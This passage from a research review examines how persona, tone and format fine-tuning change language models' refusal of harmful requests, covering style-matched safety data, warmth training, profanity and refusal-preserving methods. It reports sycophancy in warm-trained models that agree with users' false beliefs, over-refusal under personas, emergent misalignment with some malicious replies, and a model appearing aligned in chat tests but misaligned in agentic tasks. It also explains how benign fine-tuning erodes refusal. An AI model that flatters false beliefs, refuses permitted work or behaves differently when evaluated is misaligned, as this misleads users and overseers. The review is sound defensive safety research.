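Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *No for Some, Yes for Others* that over-refusal varied more with the model and the task than with the persona. They gave 16 models personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability and asked them to classify harmless or sensitive text. When the task was to rate offensiveness, personas raised refusals by about 13 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B but not at all in the two Qwen2.5 models. They identified refusals by matching stock phrases, and some of the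 replies they counted declined to adopt the persona rather than to do the task.

None of these studies separates a persona's voice from its values. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that either of two personas sharply reduced refusal in simulated psychology experiments, but it did not test whether a name alone would do the same. An operator could test the effect of voice more directly by writing one character in several tones with the same role and rules, adding a version with only a name, and comparing how often each version gives harmful answers or over-refuses. This would show whether voice affects refusal in that model, and it would not require access to the model's activations.

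## Fine-tuning evidence on tone, format and persona

A persona in a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A company that wants the same tone in every conversation may instead fine-tune the model on replies written in that tone. The new style may affect refusal, or the extra training may erode the earlier safety training regardless of style. To distinguish these effects, an experiment needs a control model trained on the same examples without the style.

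### Training on a format

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) experimented with formats. They took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, had GPT-4o reduce each to its core, and made six versions of the training set.

| Version | Example instruction |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "Write an article that explains the role of analytics in marketing" |
| Style removed | "Explain the role of analytics in marketing" |
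| List, named first | "Create a list to explain the role of analytics in marketing" |
| List, named last | "Explain the role of analytics in marketing by creating a list" |
| Poem, named first | "Write a poem to explain the role of analytics in marketing" |
| Poem, named last | "Explain the role of analytics in marketing by writing a poem" |

GPT-4o wrote the replies, and Xiao and colleagues discarded any that touched on safety. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different versions and tested it on 2,134 harmful requests, each rewritten in all six ways.

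Compliance with harmful requests rose after every kind of training, which is a general effect of fine-tuning. It rose much more when the requests asked for the trained format, and this extra rise is the effect of style. Whether the format came first or last made little difference. Training on lists also caused the largest rise on requests in other formats, while training on the original, varied wording caused the smallest rise overall. Replacing part of the styled data with style-free instructions removed much of the extra rise. The pattern was the same for news stories and legal documents as for lists and poems.

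Xiao and colleagues tested whether a list-trained model had only learned to answer after the words "Create a list to". Harmful compliance still rose significantly when harmful requests asked for a list in other words. It rose much less when the training and test requests shared words but not the request for a list. The model had therefore linked answering to the meaning of the request for a list, not just to its exact words.

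Kim and Kim found the reverse with "Thank you for asking!", a friendly opening that caused over-refusal because it had always preceded a refusal in training. Here, a format had always come with an answer in training, and the model became more willing to answer harmful requests in that format.

In the experiment, the format appeared in both the user's instruction and the reply. A company training a casual tone would normally restyle only the replies, so its users' requests would not contain the trained style. The experiment is therefore a better guide for a product that drafts legal documents than for one that only needs to sound friendlier.

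### Fifty safety examples in the trained style

In a larger experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six styles. They also tested a defence called SafeStyle, which adds 50 safety examples, one for every 200 ordinary ones. Each is a harmful request with a refusal, rewritten to match the style of the training data. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests in the trained style.

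| Trained style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | Safety examples in the trained style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Without safety examples, the change in harmful compliance ranged from −6.0 to +70.5 points in Qwen2.5-3B and from +1.6 to +43.7 in Gemma-3-12B. Legal documents caused the largest rise in all three models. SafeStyle kept harmful compliance below its original level for every style in every model, but slightly reduced the gains in style. For legal documents, Llama's win rate against reference answers rose by 16.4 points with SafeStyle and by 19.7 without it.

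Other defences were less reliable. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt after training still left Llama's harmful compliance on legal documents 31.0 points higher than before. Limiting how far training could change the first few tokens of a reply worked well in Llama, where harmful compliance never rose by more than 0.6 points. But in Gemma, harmful compliance still rose by 26.7 points for Shakespearean English, and the method weakened the style in several cases.

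Matching the style of safety examples to the training data matters less when the data have no dominant style. Training Llama on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 varied instructions, raised its harmful compliance by 41.6 points without safety examples. Harmful compliance fell by 3.7 points when the training included ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 when it included style-matched ones.

A standard benchmark, which uses requests in their original wording, can miss a large rise in harmful compliance. After training on news stories, Llama's harmful compliance rose by only 0.8 points on the original wording but by 34.2 points when the requests asked for a news story. After training on legal documents, it rose by 52.3 points even on the original wording.

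These results suggest that refusal and format are separable if the training data separate them. If a model couldn't write a legal document without also becoming more compliant, 50 examples would not have fixed the problem. However, harmful compliance often fell below its original level, so the models may have become stricter in the trained style. Xiao and colleagues measured the quality of answers to ordinary requests, which doesn't show whether the models refused more harmless requests that sound harmful.

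### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth is closer to what most companies mean by tone. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on trivia, medical questions, popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

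The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the warm models' errors. But the instructions for the warm rewrites asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The warm models may therefore have learned to support the user, and this may have caused the errors, rather than the friendly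 register.

The warm and original models refused harmful AdvBench requests at similar rates. The training data probably helped, because Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six kinds of conversation and included refusals as one of them to avoid training the models out of refusing. Their result shows that a model can become warmer and keep refusing when its training includes warm refusals, but the outcome might have been different without those examples. AdvBench also consists of plain requests, and steering experiments often found much larger changes in refusal on adversarial ones.

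How often a model agrees with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy) can change separately from how often it complies with harmful requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that an intervention that lowered sycophancy did not consistently improve refusal, and that the opposite intervention raised sycophancy with little change in refusal. A developer who trains for warmth therefore has to measure both sycophancy and refusal.

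### Warmth and harmful requests

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report a much larger effect of warmth on refusal. They trained four models on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of conversations about emotional situations, and tested them on 300 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 60% to 88% in Mistral-7B and from 37% to 59% in SmolLM3-3B, but fell from 94% to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B.

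These rates may greatly overstate the harm. Cheung and Yang counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of about 30 refusal phrases. This rule misclassifies refusals written in an unusual tone. A model trained on sympathetic conversation might respond to a harmful request with "Oh no, what happened?", which contains neither a refusal phrase nor any harmful information. Their second measure, on 265 other prompts, has the same weakness. The Llama result is weak evidence either way, because that model had almost no refusals to lose. Its rate started at 94%, which Cheung and Yang attribute to minimal safety training.

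EmpatheticDialogues differs from ordinary chat data in topic and length as well as warmth. A second experiment controlled for topic and length by rewriting conversations from a single source, the public dataset that Ibrahim and colleagues used. One training set had warm replies. Another kept the original replies but made the users disagreeable (blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure). A third paired disagreeable users with warm, de-escalating replies. The table shows harmful compliance by the same phrase-based measure.

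| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 60.7% | 38.0% | 95.7% |
| Warm replies | 49.0% | 36.0% | 51.7% | 56.3% |
| Disagreeable users, original replies | 35.7% | 32.3% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| Disagreeable users, warm replies | 41.3% | 26.7% | 42.3% | 27.7% |

Training on warm replies raised measured harmful compliance in two models and lowered it in the other two. Training on the paired data led to less harmful compliance than training on warm replies alone in all four models, although the difference was small in Qwen. Compared with no fine-tuning, the paired data lowered harmful compliance in Mistral and Llama but left it slightly higher in Qwen and SmolLM3. An automatic measure of warmth rose above its original level in every model trained on the paired data. Cheung and Yang write that the pairing improved on both measures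 in all four models, despite the slightly higher harmful compliance in Qwen and SmolLM3.

Their explanation is that warm replies in ordinary conversations nearly always go along with the user, so a model learns warmth and compliance together. Conversations with disagreeable users add examples of warm replies that don't go along with the user. This is plausible, but GPT-4o's instructions also differed between the two datasets. Those for the paired data included refusing harmful requests when needed and avoiding sycophantic agreement. Those for the warm replies included neither, so some of the benefit could come from these safety instructions.

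The set with disagreeable users and original replies avoids that problem, and it had the lowest rate in three of the four models. But its replies kept ChatGPT's usual wording, which probably included the stock refusals that the measure detects. Models trained on warm replies may have been more likely to refuse in different words, which the measure could miss. Even the published example of a successful warm refusal doesn't clearly refuse. When a user asks how to torture someone, the model apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if the user explains.

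Cheung and Yang also measured the angle between a warmth direction and a compliance direction. The warmth direction came from contrasting emotional conversations with neutral ones, and the compliance direction from contrasting harmful requests that the original Llama model answered with those it refused. The table shows the average absolute cosine across the middle range of layer values.

| Model | Before training | After warm replies | After paired data |
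|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

They read this as tentative evidence that the paired data decouple warmth from compliance, since the cosine between the two was lower after training on the paired data than after training on warm replies in three of the four models. But most of the differences are tiny, and the cosine doesn't track behaviour. Training on warm replies halved the cosine in Qwen and more than halved it in SmolLM3, yet measured harmful compliance rose in both. Mistral had the lowest cosine before training, but training on EmpatheticDialogues raised its harmful compliance by 29 points. A developer therefore can't use a low cosine between warmth and compliance as a sign that warmth training is safe.

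### Training on tone alone

Swearing is a more precise test of tone, because a rewrite can add it without adding sympathy or agreement. An informal experiment on LessWrong, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, started with Llama-3.1-8B's replies to requests for information about Wikipedia topics. A second model rewrote the replies to add frequent swearing while keeping the facts the same. That model and a third then screened out rewrites that changed anything else, for example by insulting the reader. The experimenter fine-tuned one copy of Llama on about 2,000 profane replies and a control copy on the original neutral replies.

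Both copies then answered open-ended questions used in research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. An automated judge gave many of the profane model's replies very low scores for alignment with human values. The experimenter read the 75 lowest-scoring replies and considered only ten clearly malicious and two selfish. The control produced no malicious replies. Most of the low-scoring replies were rude, odd or politically radical, which fits a character who swears a lot.

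The judge still penalised swearing after the experimenter instructed it to ignore tone, so the experiment would have greatly exaggerated the effect without the manual review. The ten malicious replies still suggest that changing a model's register can alter what it proposes as well as its tone, although the profane model was also less coherent. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another informal post, reports that training on crude but harmless answers also made harmful replies more frequent, though still rare.

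Neither experiment tested refusal of harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold training comes closer because it held the conversations fixed and also measured refusal in the warm models. None of these studies trained a model on a casual or rude tone, compared it with a neutral-tone control, and counted harmful answers using a judge checked on both tones.

### When ordinary training weakens refusal

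Experiments on style need a neutral-tone control because fine-tuning on harmless data with no special style can also weaken refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) updated all of a model's weights on 100 ordinary instructions. To disturb refusal as little as possible, the experimenters tried choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training. This cut harmful compliance from 83.0% to 54.2% in one condition, but it stayed above 52% in every condition. Conflict with safety training therefore affected how much refusal weakened, but general drift in the weights was enough to weaken it.

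Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that fine-tuning three models on ordinary harmless data left their harmfulness close to its original level. Refusal weakened much more when the training examples reversed the models' own refusals. The two studies disagree about ordinary data, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used LoRA instead of updating all the weights.

Training strength could also help explain the conflicting results on warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their open models with a LoRA learning rate of 0.00001 and evaluated them after two passes through the data. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times higher, larger LoRA updates and up to five passes. Their models may have lost some refusals because training changed them more, regardless of the data's tone. A developer can reduce this risk by stopping training once the style appears. In Ibrahim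 and colleagues' models, warmth rose sharply over the first two passes and then levelled off.

### Keeping training away from the refusal directions

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by moving activations along the refusal directions, a training method could penalise that movement. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze the model's weights and train a small module that adds an edit Δ(h) to the activation h at selected layers. Before training, they estimate a refusal cone from the original model, like those that Wollschläger and colleagues found. If the columns of B are the cone's perpendicular unit vectors, then P = BBᵀ projects any vector onto the space they span. The training loss is

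L = L_task + λ · average of ‖PΔ(h)‖²

where L_task is the usual loss on the training replies and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose refusal lies along the first of two coordinates. An edit of (0.3, 0.4) has a penalty of 0.09, while (0, 0.5) has the same length and no penalty. Training can use the second coordinate freely but has to pay for using the first.

In the main test, harmful compliance in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B reached 67.5–75.0% across three benchmarks after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. With RefusalGuard, compliance was 0.9–3.0%. With two other methods that change a model's internal representations to prevent harmful output, it was 10.5–30.0%.

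Another result in the same table casts doubt on these low rates. On a separate measure of harmfulness, 21–35% of the replies from RefusalGuard models received the highest or nearly the highest rating, roughly 8 to 25 times the harmful-compliance rate for those models. For LoRA, the two figures were close, as one would expect. Either many RefusalGuard replies that counted as refusals contained harmful material, or one of the measures is unreliable. Both possibilities weaken the claim that refusal survived almost intact.

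RefusalGuard also scored 6 to 10 points lower than LoRA on mathematics, general instructions and reasoning. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe this as a modest loss in exchange for safety, but it could be too large for a company that only wants a different tone.

The penalty applies to the training prompts, which were harmful in the main experiment. If a style dataset contains only harmless prompts, the module can learn to avoid the refusal directions on those prompts and still move along them on harmful ones. Including some harmful prompts when calculating the penalty would address this. Later layers could also turn a permitted edit into a change in refusal, as happened with orthogonal refusal directions. If a tone shares directions with refusal, the penalty will make that tone harder to learn.

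Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also ran tests with harmless data on mathematics, medicine and general instructions, but none of these datasets targets a style. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, cites evidence that safety and capability updates aren't linearly separable. It treats separability as something to test in each model, and the same approach makes sense for style.

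### What to put in the training data

The best-supported precaution is to include refusals written in the new style in the fine-tuning data. If every casual reply in the data helps the user, the model gets no examples of casual refusals. Xiao and colleagues' ratio of 50 safety examples to 10,000 ordinary ones is a reasonable starting point. However, they tested it on conspicuous styles, such as lists, legal documents and Shakespearean English, and not on subtle changes of voice. A bank that wants a relaxed assistant could include "Nope, count me out. Faking a prescription is a crime" alongside relaxed answers about overdrafts.

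These refusals should give reasons and vary in how they begin, because a catchphrase such as "Nope, count me out" could cause over-refusal, as the stock statements did in Kim and Kim's experiments. Including harmless requests that sound harmful, with full answers in the same voice, would help counter this.

Fine-tuning data for a warm persona should also show the model correcting people kindly. For example, if a user is upset and wrong about a medicine, the reply should acknowledge the distress and still correct the mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of this kind, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested whether training on them preserves accuracy.

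Developers should run the training prompts through the original model before fine-tuning. If it refuses some of them, training on examples that answer those prompts will teach it to stop refusing, even if the answers are harmless. Removing a few such examples takes little work. A project meant to reduce over-refusal may need them, but its developers should then expect refusal to change and test it more thoroughly.

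### What to measure before and after

A developer needs three models to separate the effect of style from the effect of fine-tuning in general: the original, one trained on replies in a neutral tone, and one trained on the same replies in the style being tested. Suppose their harmful-compliance rates are 5%, 12% and 20%. Fine-tuning in general accounts for 7 points of the rise (12 − 5) and the style for the other 8 (20 − 12). Without the neutral model, all 15 points would look like an effect of style. The two fine-tuned models should have the same training settings, because a higher learning rate in one would distort the comparison.

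The harmful requests should appear in their original wording, in the trained format and in a few other formats. They should include adversarial requests from a public benchmark, since both steering and fine-tuning can weaken refusal of other harmful requests while barely affecting refusal of plain ones. The same models should also be tested on harmless requests that sound harmful and on factual questions in which the user states a false belief or expresses distress.

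Small test sets can't detect small changes. With 300 requests and a rate of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 300), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors in two models are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a gap of less than 8 points could easily be chance. The comparison is usually more precise if researchers give both models the same requests and count how many replies changed from refusal to a harmful answer and how many changed the other way.

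Searching for refusal phrases is the worst way to measure refusal after a model has been trained on tone. A judge should assess whether the reply contains harmful help, and people should check a sample of the judge's labels for replies in both the old and the new tone, because the judge in the profanity experiment marked down rude replies. Rating how harmful the answers are is also useful alongside counting refusals, because the RefusalGuard results look much less reassuring on harmfulness ratings than on refusal counts.

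General ability tests are no substitute, since the warm models' scores on them barely changed. An ordinary chat-based safety test is also not enough for a model that will use tools or take actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which further safety training made a model look aligned in chat tests while it remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

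If a restyled model refuses less, a harmfulness probe retrained on it can help diagnose why. If the model answers harmful requests more often but still represents them as harmful, as the fine-tuned models did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an internal monitor could catch some of the failures.

A company can also try to set the tone without changing the weights. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt, accuracy fell less than after fine-tuning, and the drops were less consistent, although one model still lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Steering vectors with their harmful component removed are another option, but researchers have tested them mainly on traits such as power-seeking, not on tones. A system prompt is the easiest of the three to withdraw if the tests go badly, so it makes sense to try it first and to fine-tune only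 if the model doesn't keep the tone.
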